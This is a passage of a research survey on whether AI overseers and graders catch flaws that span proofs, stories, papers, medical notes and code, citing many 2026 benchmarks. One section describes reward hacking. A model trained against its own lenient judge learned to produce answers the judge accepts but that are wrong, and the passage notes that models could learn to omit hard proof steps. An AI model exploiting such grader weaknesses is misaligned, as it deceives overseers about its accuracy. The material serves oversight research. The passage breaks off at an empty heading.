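Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, worked out how much looping reduces the tokens a transformer needs to imitate a Turing machine. If the transformer runs its block of layers L times per token, it needs only 1/L as many reasoning tokens and 1/L as much context. A simulation that would take 32,000 written tokens takes 2,000 with 16 loops. The model does the same amount of serial work but writes down only every sixteenth state.

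The construction assumes that the input is already in the model's memory in the right arrangement, and it doesn't count the work of putting it there. Zhou and Lu also conjecture that training could struggle to find such a model, because ordinary next-token prediction gives no feedback on the states between written tokens. If overseers come to work this way, the number of tokens in their reasoning will no longer indicate how much serial computation they did.

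Small looped models have followed chains somewhat longer than those in their training data. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, tested two designs on a task where the model starts at one entity in a network of facts and follows a list of relations, such as "employer of" or "located in". The models were trained on chains of up to 11 relations, with feedback only on the final answer. One design keeps the current entity in a fixed position and moves its attention along the list, while the other passes the entity from position to position.

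Both designs still worked on chains of 14 relations. Liang and colleagues tested whether the models used the intermediate entities by replacing one partway through with an entity from another example. In the second design, the final answer changed to match the replacement in 73% of cases. On much longer chains, both designs became unreliable. The internal signals that sustain the computation degraded, and the models rarely corrected mistakes, so one wrong entity made the later ones wrong too.

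On some tasks the models reached correct answers by shortcuts, without representing every intermediate state. A developer therefore could not conclude from a looped overseer's correct verdict that it had followed the argument, and would have no written reasoning to check.

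## Missed errors in mathematical proofs

If representational limits matter in practice, AI graders should miss flaws that span many steps of a proof more often than flaws within a single step. Several 2026 studies measure how often AI graders accept flawed proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, and some classify the flaws by type. None appears to report how the miss rate depends on the number of steps a flaw spans.

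### What a fair comparison needs

A count of missed flaws is hard to interpret without a count of all the flaws. Suppose a grader accepts 40 proofs that omit a case and 10 that contain an arithmetic slip. If the test set has 400 proofs with an omitted case and 20 with a slip, the grader misses 10% of the omissions and 50% of the slips.

Experts therefore have to label every flaw, including those that graders catch, and record how many steps a reader must compare or chain together to see it. The long-range and short-range flaws must also be equally difficult in other respects. A grader may miss a circular argument in topology, for example, because it is weak in topology. The cleanest design would start from one correct proof and make two flawed copies, for instance by changing a sign in step 6 of one and deriving step 3 from step 9 in the other. Each change would have to break the proof, because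 a grader can reasonably overlook a harmless slip.

Flaws called "gaps" differ in how much a reader must examine to find them. If a proof moves from one line to the next without a reason, the reader can see this in those two lines and only has to check that no earlier line supplies the reason. If a proof by cases leaves out a case, the reader has to compare the list of cases with the problem. If an argument is circular, the reader may have to follow a chain of steps of any length.

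Flawed proofs with no wrong step are common, at least in student work. For *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 proofs from user studies of a proof-checking tool. They found a wrong step in 57 proofs. Another 24, or 30% of the 81 flawed proofs, were incomplete but contained only correct steps.

### How often graders accept flawed proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error that broke each proof's argument (a fatal error) and any earlier errors that a small correction would fix (recoverable errors). One proof tried to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Its recoverable error was a sign convention in step 5. Its fatal error, in step 9, was to treat the circle as the minimum because it was the only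 candidate, without proving that a minimum exists.

These are some of the results:

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% |

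Graders would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept plausible proofs on which repeated runs of a smaller verifier disagreed. They also counted proofs with only recoverable errors as flawed, so some of the acceptances are defensible. They don't give a separate acceptance rate for proofs with fatal errors.

A grader can correctly reject a proof without finding its error. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but scored only 55.1 out of 100 on them when a second model also gave marks for locating and explaining the right error.

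In QEDBENCH, Gonzalez and colleagues counted a proof as passing if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that human experts had marked as failing, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested experts and models on grading 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions and inserted errors that the marking scheme would penalise, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. Experts and models then marked each solution from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalises large disagreements most. Two experts reached 0.76. No model in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking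 scheme, and the best model without them scored 0.53. Inserting errors into correct solutions comes close to the ideal design, but the main results measure agreement on marks, not how often graders miss flaws of a given span.

There is less evidence on research-level proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a judge that read whole proofs caught the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), researchers inspected ten computer science proofs that AI verifiers had accepted, and all ten were correct. But with a sample that small, up to 26% of accepted proofs could be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

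The newest graders in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Stronger models have come out since, and their error rates may be quite different.

### Which flaws the graders missed

Kong and colleagues sorted the flawed proofs that two of their graders accepted. Intern-S2-Preview-35B is a smaller open model. Because Kong and colleagues did not record how many steps each flaw spans, the last column is only an estimate from their definitions:

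| Flaw in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 | the leap, and whether an earlier step justifies it |
| Computational error | 15 | 32 | usually one step |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 | the proof against the problem |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 | the proof against the problem |
| Wrong reference to another step | 11 | 14 | two or three steps |
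| False mathematical claim | 5 | 14 | one step |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 | a chain of steps |
| Other | 2 | 7 | varies |
| Total | 112 | 251 | |

Kong and colleagues group leaps, computational errors, false claims and circular reasoning as "reasoning errors". Together, these and structural errors (incomplete arguments and wrong references) make up nearly 90% of GPT-5.5's misses and 84% of Intern-S2's. Kong and colleagues conclude that graders struggle with flaws that take "global scrutiny" to find. But the reasoning errors include many that a reader can see in one step, and only three of GPT-5.5's 112 misses were circular arguments. The paper also doesn't give the number of flaws of each type that the graders caught.

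A rough substitute is the mix of flaws in the failed proofs that the same two models wrote for another part of the benchmark. Circular reasoning made up 4.3% of GPT-5.5's failed proofs and 6.2% of Intern-S2's, but only 2.7% and 2.4% of the flaws they missed as graders. Computational errors made up 1.1% and 6.2% of the failed proofs, but 13.4% and 12.7% of the missed flaws. This gives no sign that circular arguments are especially easy to miss, but the evidence is weak because the proofs are different and the grading test also counts recoverable slips as flaws.

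In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage grader built on gpt-oss-120b. The grader first compared a solution's final answer with the known one, then checked whether the written argument was complete. They compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with GPT-5.4's and examined the 17 disagreements by hand. The grader was wrong in 13 of them. It accepted a solution that left out an important step in 10, was too strict in 2, and was misled by a confusing problem statement in 1.

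This pattern does not establish that the models failed to read globally. Petrov and colleagues did not record how far apart the parts of the proof around each missing step were, and most of the incomplete solutions followed an approach that could plausibly have led to a full proof. A grader that filled in the missing step itself would make the same mistake. The hand check covered only proofs on which the two models disagreed, so it could not reveal any proof on which both were wrong.

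Graders miss some errors that fit in one line. One QEDBENCH problem asked for a proof of a false algebraic statement, and some solvers derived it by falsely claiming that the ring of polynomials in two variables is a principal ideal domain. Nearly every AI judge gave such proofs 0.9, while the experts gave them 0. Context can also hide a local error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that in formal logic, models often write faulty inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation.

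### Limits, short reasoning, weak mathematics or leniency

The one-pass limits don't apply to the graders that Kong and colleagues tested, because these could write up to 128,000 tokens. A reasoning overseer with that much room should easily trace the citations in the proof about circles, which has only ten steps. AI judges do sometimes catch circular reasoning, as one did in an example in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025).

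Detecting the missing existence argument in the circle proof doesn't need a long chain of reasoning either. The grader has to recognise that step 9 depends on a minimum existing, then search the earlier steps for a proof of its existence. The search is a lookup, which is easy even in one pass. Recognising what to look for is harder because it requires knowing the mathematics.

More reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 reject flawed proofs. It accepted 26.2% of them at its high reasoning setting and 26.7% at its highest. The same change raised its success rate at writing undergraduate proofs from 53.3% to 64.5%. Kong and colleagues did not test much less reasoning, which might have made its grading worse.

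Weak mathematical ability explains more of the missed errors. On 31 problems used in both the proof-writing and grading tests, models that wrote better proofs generally rejected more flawed ones. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order. But Claude Opus 4.8, second only to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate proofs, accepted more flawed proofs than much weaker provers did. Since it also accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs, its threshold for rejecting a proof was probably too high.

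QEDBENCH gives direct evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro can be lenient even after it finds a fatal flaw in a proof. One problem asked for a function that belongs to the space Lᵖ but to no other space Lᑫ. The model correctly explained that a solver's function failed for every q below p, so the proof did not achieve its purpose, but still gave the proof 0.5. It also gave up to 0.5 to responses that contained only the problem statement and an error message. None of these scores counts as a pass, so they don't explain the 38% false-acceptance rate.

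Judges may accept some flawed proofs because they are following their instructions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which mainly concerns checking proofs block by block, instructs its ordinary judge to fill routine gaps itself and not to add several small gaps together into one error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives a stricter rule, which is to flag a step if the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not supply the missing reason by standard methods. However, prompts have a limited effect. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, its false-acceptance rate fell only from 38.0% to 34.4%.

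Asking a model a different question can help more than asking the same one repeatedly. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible mark and then repeatedly judge which argument was fairest. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its average overmarking fell from 1.35 points to 0.34. Taking the most common mark from 16 ordinary attempts left its agreement at 0.45, so the gain did not come just from running the model more often. The two methods differed little for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose agreement rose from 0.59 to 0.66 when it judged the arguments and to 0.64 when the most common mark was used.

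Training has a larger effect. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2 to grade proofs, using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and rewarded it for explaining the right error. On 94 held-out proofs, the share of flawed proofs it accepted fell from 48.4% to 23.0%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted rose from 76.1% to 81.4%. The training changed the weights but not the architecture, so many of the original misses came from what the model had learned. The grading pipeline also supplies a reference solution, which makes the task easier.

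Lenient grading and weak mathematical ability explain these results better than a limit on what the graders can represent. The results don't rule out such a limit for one-pass graders or for much longer proofs. Testing for it in those cases would require proofs with flaws of known span.

### Correct steps that never become a solution

A model may be able to solve every part of a problem and still fail to combine the parts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, measured this in models that solve problems. For each of 354 mathematics problems, a stronger model wrote a list of intermediate results, called milestones. Six models then made eight attempts at each milestone separately, and eight at the full problem under each of three conditions: no help, the list of milestones, or the list with all the answers.

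On 33–48% of the problems, depending on which model was tested, the model solved every milestone separately but never the full problem, even when given all the milestone answers. Wang and colleagues call this the composition gap. Removing cases that an AI review attributed to grading or formatting errors reduced the gap to 24–37%. These shares don't apply to mathematics in general, because they selected problems on which a small base model had solved the milestones but not the full problem.

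Some of the remaining cases have other causes, such as a list of milestones that omits a connecting step. Wang and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-8B, all the milestone answers for 18 problems that they had labelled as genuine failures to combine steps. It solved 16 at least once in eight attempts. On one problem, however, it solved both milestones separately in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times, even when given both answers. The smaller count is better evidence of a real difficulty with combining steps than the headline percentages are.

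A judge that gives credit for correct parts can hide this failure. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with a program that checks final answers symbolically, on 997 responses. GPT-5.5 accepted 12.7% of the responses that the program rejected, and rejected only 0.1% that it accepted. A review of 34 disagreements found that the program or its reference answer was wrong in about two thirds. In the other third, GPT-5.5 was too lenient, mostly because it gave credit for unfinished work. If that sample is typical, GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 4% of the responses. The comparison shows leniency about completeness, but it doesn't measure how far apart the relevant steps were.

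### Training a model against a lenient judge

A grader's mistakes matter more when a developer uses its verdicts as rewards. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and train on those judgments. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, the judge passed 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

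The judge's reward caused the change. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three points. The misleading answers had a clean structure but wrong arithmetic. They were shorter than before, so the judge was not just responding to length.

Let a be the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

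pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

When the model's accuracy is 20%, the judge can overstate it by up to 80 points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. A similar model that could write out its reasoning started at 84% accuracy on another test set, so the judge could overstate its accuracy by at most 16 points, and the observed gap was 9. The danger is therefore greatest on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

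The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. When the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit first reduced this to 1.2%, even though it could still see the answer under review. If the judge's answer is independent and it accepts only an exact match, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge makes the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. When this method supplied the reward, false acceptances stayed at zero throughout training.

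Zhou's tests used final answers that a program can compare exactly. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no steps, so a judge that first writes its own proof still has to decide whether the other one works. It could detect that its own proof needed a case or condition that the other omits. Attempting a proof first would help less on theorems that the judge can't prove.

### When more judges help

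*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the graders used for reinforcement learning. Language models that act as graders tend to accept too many answers. On a standard set of mathematics problems, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

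Random errors mostly slow training. In a simple model of training, a grader with false-acceptance rate f and false-rejection rate m provides 1 − f − m times the learning signal of an error-free grader. For the first grader, this is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about half. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, because training reinforces whatever triggers them, and accuracy can then stall or collapse. A grader that regularly accepts proofs with missing steps may create this problem, since a model can learn to leave out the hard steps.

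A test on a fixed set of answers may also understate the problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes because they tended to make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r between their errors, n judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones by a standard formula, so nine are worth two when r is about 0.44.

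Zhou found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 among judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In one training run, all three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their errors were independent. Over three runs, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 44% to 65% as the model trained against its own judgments. Using the whole panel's agreement as the reward did not fix this.

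Running a single grader several times can remove errors that it makes in only some runs. When Kong and colleagues required all eight runs of their trained grader to accept a proof, the share of flawed proofs accepted fell from 23.0% to 15.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

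## Missed contradictions, omissions and defects in long documents and code

A non-local flaw in a story, scientific paper, medical note or program is usually a contradiction between distant passages or an omission. It could be hard to spot because of the distance between the passages, the number of passages a reader must link, or the total length of the text. Distance alone should matter little to a transformer, because attention compares any two positions directly. Each additional passage to link adds a reasoning step. Length increases the amount of searching, since a text with four times as many sentences has about 16 times as many pairs to compare. In most tests all three grow together, so it is hard to tell which causes the misses.

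### Plot holes in stories

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models notice when a story contradicts itself. To make a plot hole, a language model splits a story into three acts and picks a fact from the first act that is moderately important to the plot. It then rewrites the story as if that fact were false. Joining the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts creates a contradiction, though each act makes sense by itself. For example, the first act might say that a shepherd can't swim, and the third might have him swim across a lake to fetch help.

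At least three people checked each edited story, and 207 passed. These and 207 unedited stories average 731 words. A second set of 200 longer stories averages 2,703 words. A model has to decide whether each story has a plot hole. To get the full score for a flawed story, it must also point to the contradictory passage and the earlier passage it contradicts.

| Reader | Right verdict, short | Full score, short | Right verdict, long | Full score, long |
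|---|---|---|---|---|
| English undergraduates | 76% | 68% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| Small model comparing sentence pairs | 53% | 4% | 48% | 0% |
| Always answering "no plot hole" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

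The best models matched the nine undergraduates on the short stories, but on the long ones even o1 hardly beat a rule that always answers "no plot hole". The number of linked passages probably doesn't explain the drop, because the edits in both sets contradict a single fact. The effects of length and distance are harder to separate, because the fact always comes from the first act and the contradiction from a later one, so they are further apart in longer stories. Sclar and colleagues measured human performance only on the short stories. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better.

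The small model in the table checked every pair of sentences for contradictions. It did badly because sentences that clash in isolation can be consistent in the story. In one story, a dragon goes to sleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. The first and last events seem to conflict unless the reader knows the second. When Claude 3.5 Haiku summarised this story, it left out the waking, which created a real contradiction. Earlier theory treats finding a contradiction as comparing two statements, which is easy even in one pass. But in ordinary prose, a reader must also check that no third passage reconciles them.

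More reasoning often made no difference or made performance worse. When o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its full score fell from 52% to 47% on the short stories and from 46% to 7% on the long ones. Sclar and colleagues saw reasoning models settle on a wrong suspicion and keep building on it. Models also reported contradictions that weren't there. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected when a character tried on several suits after vowing not to try any suit more than once. The undergraduates rarely made such errors, and their mistakes mostly came from overlooking details.

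A later checker, described in *Lost in Stories* (2026), extracts passages that are likely to cause contradictions, such as statements about time or a character's traits. It then compares these passages in pairs and quotes the evidence for each contradiction. Comparing only the extracted passages makes the search much smaller, but the checker could still report a false contradiction if it doesn't extract the passage that resolves an apparent conflict.

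### Contradictions and errors in reports and papers

Knowing that a document contradicts itself is of little use if nobody can find the contradiction. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the sentences that a model cites as evidence. If a model flags 80% of the inconsistent documents and cites all the right sentences in 75% of those, it has located only 60% of the inconsistencies. A model could inflate this score by citing every sentence, so the paper also counts how many of the cited sentences are correct.

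Their main data come from ContraDoc, a set of 891 documents of about 38 sentences each, half of which contain one inconsistent sentence. They deleted the sentences that a model had cited and asked it to search the rest for more contradictions. This found more of the evidence, and a final filtering step kept the list of cited sentences short. They tested only GPT-4o and a Llama model, both from 2024, and left the effects of document length and of the number of linked sentences to future work. They also cite psychological research from the 1990s in which human readers struggled with contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the contradictory statements were far apart.

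Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used much longer texts in *FLAWS*. They took papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference and had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 alter passages so that a key claim no longer held. This produced 713 flawed papers. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error.

| Model | Error among the first 3 passages | Error among the first 10 |
|---|---|---|
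| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even with ten guesses, the best model missed the inserted error in about 61% of the papers. These totals combine errors that an expert could spot in one equation with errors that can be found only by comparing two sections, so they are little help in judging how the distance between conflicting passages affects detection. The models may also have used some guesses on genuine mistakes already in the papers. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to make this less likely, though they also cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors.

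The clearest evidence about how the distance between relevant passages affects models comes from question answering. For *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 1,124 questions about 273 documents averaging 51 pages. They report that the amount of evidence a question needed mattered less than whether the evidence was far apart and spread over several parts of the document. But even when models had access to the right evidence, extracting accurate facts from it was still the main difficulty. A question also specifies what to look for, whereas an overseer searching for contradictions has to work that out.

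### Why attention has trouble with missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a complete document, followed by a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. One original begins 117, 121, 125, 129, and the copy begins 117, 125, 129, so the answer includes 121. The 4,302 items come from poems, number sequences and code changes. The scores are F1, so both missed lines and false reports lower them.

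Fu and colleagues suggest that attention causes the difficulty. Attention compares a query from one position in a text with vectors called keys, which belong to other positions. A deleted line has no position in the copy, so it has no key. If a model searches the copy for that line, the attention weights still add up to one, so the search returns a mixture of other lines instead of a blank.

A deletion leaves a trace where the neighbouring lines now meet. If the copy goes from 117 to 125, the model can look up 117 in the original and find that 121 comes next there. This takes a fixed number of lookups, so a transformer with enough layers can represent it if every line is different. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers learned the main step, finding a symbol's previous occurrence and reporting what followed it. Low scores on this test are therefore better evidence of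 a training problem than of a limit on the architecture.

To compare omissions with insertions, Fu and colleagues also added lines to documents instead of removing them:

| Model | Poems: added lines | Poems: missing lines | Code: added lines | Code: missing lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 99.5 | 73.5 | at least 86.2 | 35.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 99.5 | 32.8 | at least 86.2 | 29.0 |
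| GPT-4.1 mini | about 99.5 | 30.2 | at least 86.2 | 31.3 |

This comparison exaggerates the difference because the added lines came from *Harry Potter*. A model can recognise such a line in a code change without comparing the two versions.

In another test, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude's average score over all three kinds of document rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of underscores helped less. These gains fit the explanation about attention, because the model can attend to the marker. But the marker also shows where each gap is, so the model no longer has to find the gaps itself. And GPT-4.1 mini still did poorly when it only had to work out which line belonged in each marked gap.

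Longer poems were clearly harder, but length mattered much less for number sequences and code changes. Scores were also lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model that has found the start of a long gap can continue copying from the original, whereas many short gaps keep interrupting it. Reasoning raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash by only about 8% on average and used some 8,000 extra tokens per item. Moving the instructions from before the documents to after them lowered Claude's score on poems from 78.8 to 66.1, presumably because it then processed both versions before reaching the description of what to look for.

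The scores on poems and number sequences are out of date. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making benchmarks reproducible, reran the test with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. This model is also a transformer, so attention does not prevent transformers from finding missing lines when they can compare the text with the original.

### Omissions when there is no original copy

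Overseers rarely have a complete version of a document to compare it with. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a judge reads the transcript of a medical consultation and the note that an AI scribe wrote about it. The note uses different words and can leave out small talk, but if the doctor finds a positive Murphy's sign, a type of abdominal pain that suggests an inflamed gallbladder, the note should record it.

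Fox and colleagues built 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered. They tested eight simple judge designs, all based on one GPT model without reasoning. For each flawed note, they checked whether the judge scored it below an otherwise identical correct note, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%. The eight designs scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

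In practice, a judge must decide from a single note, with no correct version for comparison. The best numerical-scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Asking a judge to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds.

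Turning the search for omissions into a series of lookups helped. The judge first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether the note contains each one. The list has to come from the transcript, because an evaluator that extracts its facts from the output, as FActScore does, never lists the missing fact and so can't find the omission. Marking the gaps doesn't help here, because anyone who could mark them would already have found the omissions.

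Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. A pipeline with separate calls for listing and checking flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to do both flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The researchers chose the decision rules for both methods after seeing the results, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic. The single prompt came from an earlier automated search for better prompts, but it worked only once the model had enough reasoning budget. On held-out notes, reasoning raised its score in the paired comparison from 55% to 67%, so a small reasoning budget caused some of the original failure.

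Both methods failed when the removed fact still appeared under another heading in the note. Whether a judge should flag such a note is debatable, since a reader can still find the fact. In the paired comparison, the best of the eight simple designs scored 69% when no trace of the fact remained and 53% when the full fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

People do not seem to find omissions much harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the planted omissions and the planted errors. The physicians' task differed from the AI judges' task, so this is only a rough comparison.

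### Confirming every listed case does not show that none is missing

Suppose a model solves the equation x³ = x and answers that x is 0 or 1. Substitution confirms both answers, but −1 is also a solution, and no check on the listed answers can reveal it. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this the "completeness blind spot" of checks that test only the proposed candidates. The judge needs a different argument, such as factoring the equation into x(x − 1)(x + 1) = 0, which shows exactly three solutions.

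The same problem arises when a proof leaves out a case or software tests never try an empty input. Yin argues that a checker can establish completeness only for properties with a formal definition. A proof checker such as Lean will reject a proof by cases that doesn't cover every case of the formal statement. But if a model left out a case when it wrote that statement, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Open-ended questions, such as whether a doctor has considered every possible diagnosis, have no formal list to check against.

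Checking facts from a transcript has the same weakness, because it can't find an omitted fact that is also missing from the list of facts. Fox and colleagues tested their listing step on consultations whose facts people had written down by hand. The lists that passed an automatic audit contained 646 of 650 facts. Incomplete lists therefore probably explain few of the missed omissions, although real consultations may be messier.

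Models do much worse when they have to think of the missing items themselves. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked them to review sets of acceptable answers, such as lists of synonyms. When two members were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them only 10–15% of the time. These models proposed about 1.1 unnecessary additions to each complete set, so they did add answers readily. More capable models differed in how readily they added answers, but none reliably found the missing ones.

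### Defects that span functions and files

Suppose a function in one file returns a delay in seconds. A developer changes it to return milliseconds and updates the rest of that file, but a function in another file still treats the result as seconds. Each file looks correct by itself, but the program now waits a thousand times too long. A reviewer with both files can find the defect with one comparison. If the value passes through several functions before the program uses it, the reviewer has to trace it through each one. If the second file isn't in the reviewer's input, the reviewer can't find the defect by reasoning about the first.

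A fair test would plant the same defect within one function, between two functions and between two files, while keeping the total amount of code constant. It would also count false alarms on correct code. Two existing benchmarks measure parts of this task, but neither tests whether a reviewer notices a defect that spans files.

The code items in AbsenceBench come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. In one item, the original has a table of replacements for special characters, and the copy is missing the row for "<". A reviewer who saw only the copy would have to realise that a table with a row for ">" probably needs one for "<" too. The benchmark gives the model both versions, yet the best score in 2025 was only 40.0.

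The rerun in *Croissant Tasks* suggests that models can score this low without overlooking the gaps. When told to consider only changed lines, Claude 4 Sonnet found 99.9% of the missing lines. But it reported 13.1 lines per pull request when only 3.8 were missing, so about nine were false alarms, and its F1 was 44.7. With a more general prompt, it reported 26.1 lines and still found 92.6% of the missing ones, but its F1 fell to about 23. A code reviewer that raised this many false alarms would waste a lot of a developer's time.

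The other benchmark, CoRe, includes questions about control dependence, where one part of a program decides whether another part runs. These questions require tracing links through code, but they tell the model what to trace. *Croissant Tasks* had AI agents rebuild the test in two ways and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 489 tracing questions each time. With identical prompts, its F1 was 94.6 in one version and 80.2 in the other. The lower-scoring version limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and 15 responses were invalid, probably because the reasoning had used up the limit. *Croissant Tasks* attributes most of the difference in scores to these invalid responses.

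## Making global properties checkable with certificates and debate

A model that writes a long argument could also write material that makes the argument easier to check, such as a list of the earlier results that each step uses. This material is a certificate if simple tests on the output and the material together can establish a global property. The tests must work even if the material is wrong or deliberately misleading, because the overseer has no more reason to trust it than to trust the output. With a suitable certificate, even Minsky and Papert's diameter-limited machine, which adds up the results of tests on small regions, can judge whether a figure is connected.

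### Marking each square with a distance

Choose one filled square and write 0 in it. In every other filled square, write the number of steps from the chosen square along the shortest path through filled squares. The machine then adds:

- 1 for each filled square marked 0
- 2 for each other filled square that has no filled neighbour marked exactly one lower

It accepts if the total is below 2. Each test depends only on one square and its four neighbours. Here are small versions of two of the four pictures that defeated the machine when it had no marks:

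```
X₁₀, one piece          X₀₀, two pieces

 0  1  2  3              0  1  2  3
          4              1        4
 8  7  6  5              2  3  4  5
 9
10 11 12 13              ?  ?  ?  ?
```

If the figure is connected and the marks are correct, the total is 1, because only the chosen square is marked 0 and every other filled square has a neighbour one step closer to the chosen square.

Suppose the figure is in several pieces and someone picks the marks to fool the machine. Take a square with the lowest mark in its piece. If the mark is 0, the square adds 1. If the mark is higher, no neighbour can be one lower, so the square adds 2. Every piece therefore adds at least 1, and two or more pieces bring the total to at least 2. In X₀₀, no choice of numbers for the bottom bar can prevent this. The total can be below 2 only if the figure is in one piece or the page is blank.

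The four-picture proof relied on tests at the left end having no information about the right end. It no longer applies, because the marks at the left end now depend on where the right stroke is. *Local verification of global proofs* (2018) makes the general point that if each test is local, a certificate for a global property must carry information between distant parts.

On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, every distance is below 10,000, so 14 bits per square are enough. A program can compute all the marks in one search that visits each filled square once. Starting again at 0 after some fixed number, with a separate symbol for the chosen square, would save space, but a long ring could then carry marks that seem to fall all the way round, and it would add nothing to the total.

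### Certificates for arguments

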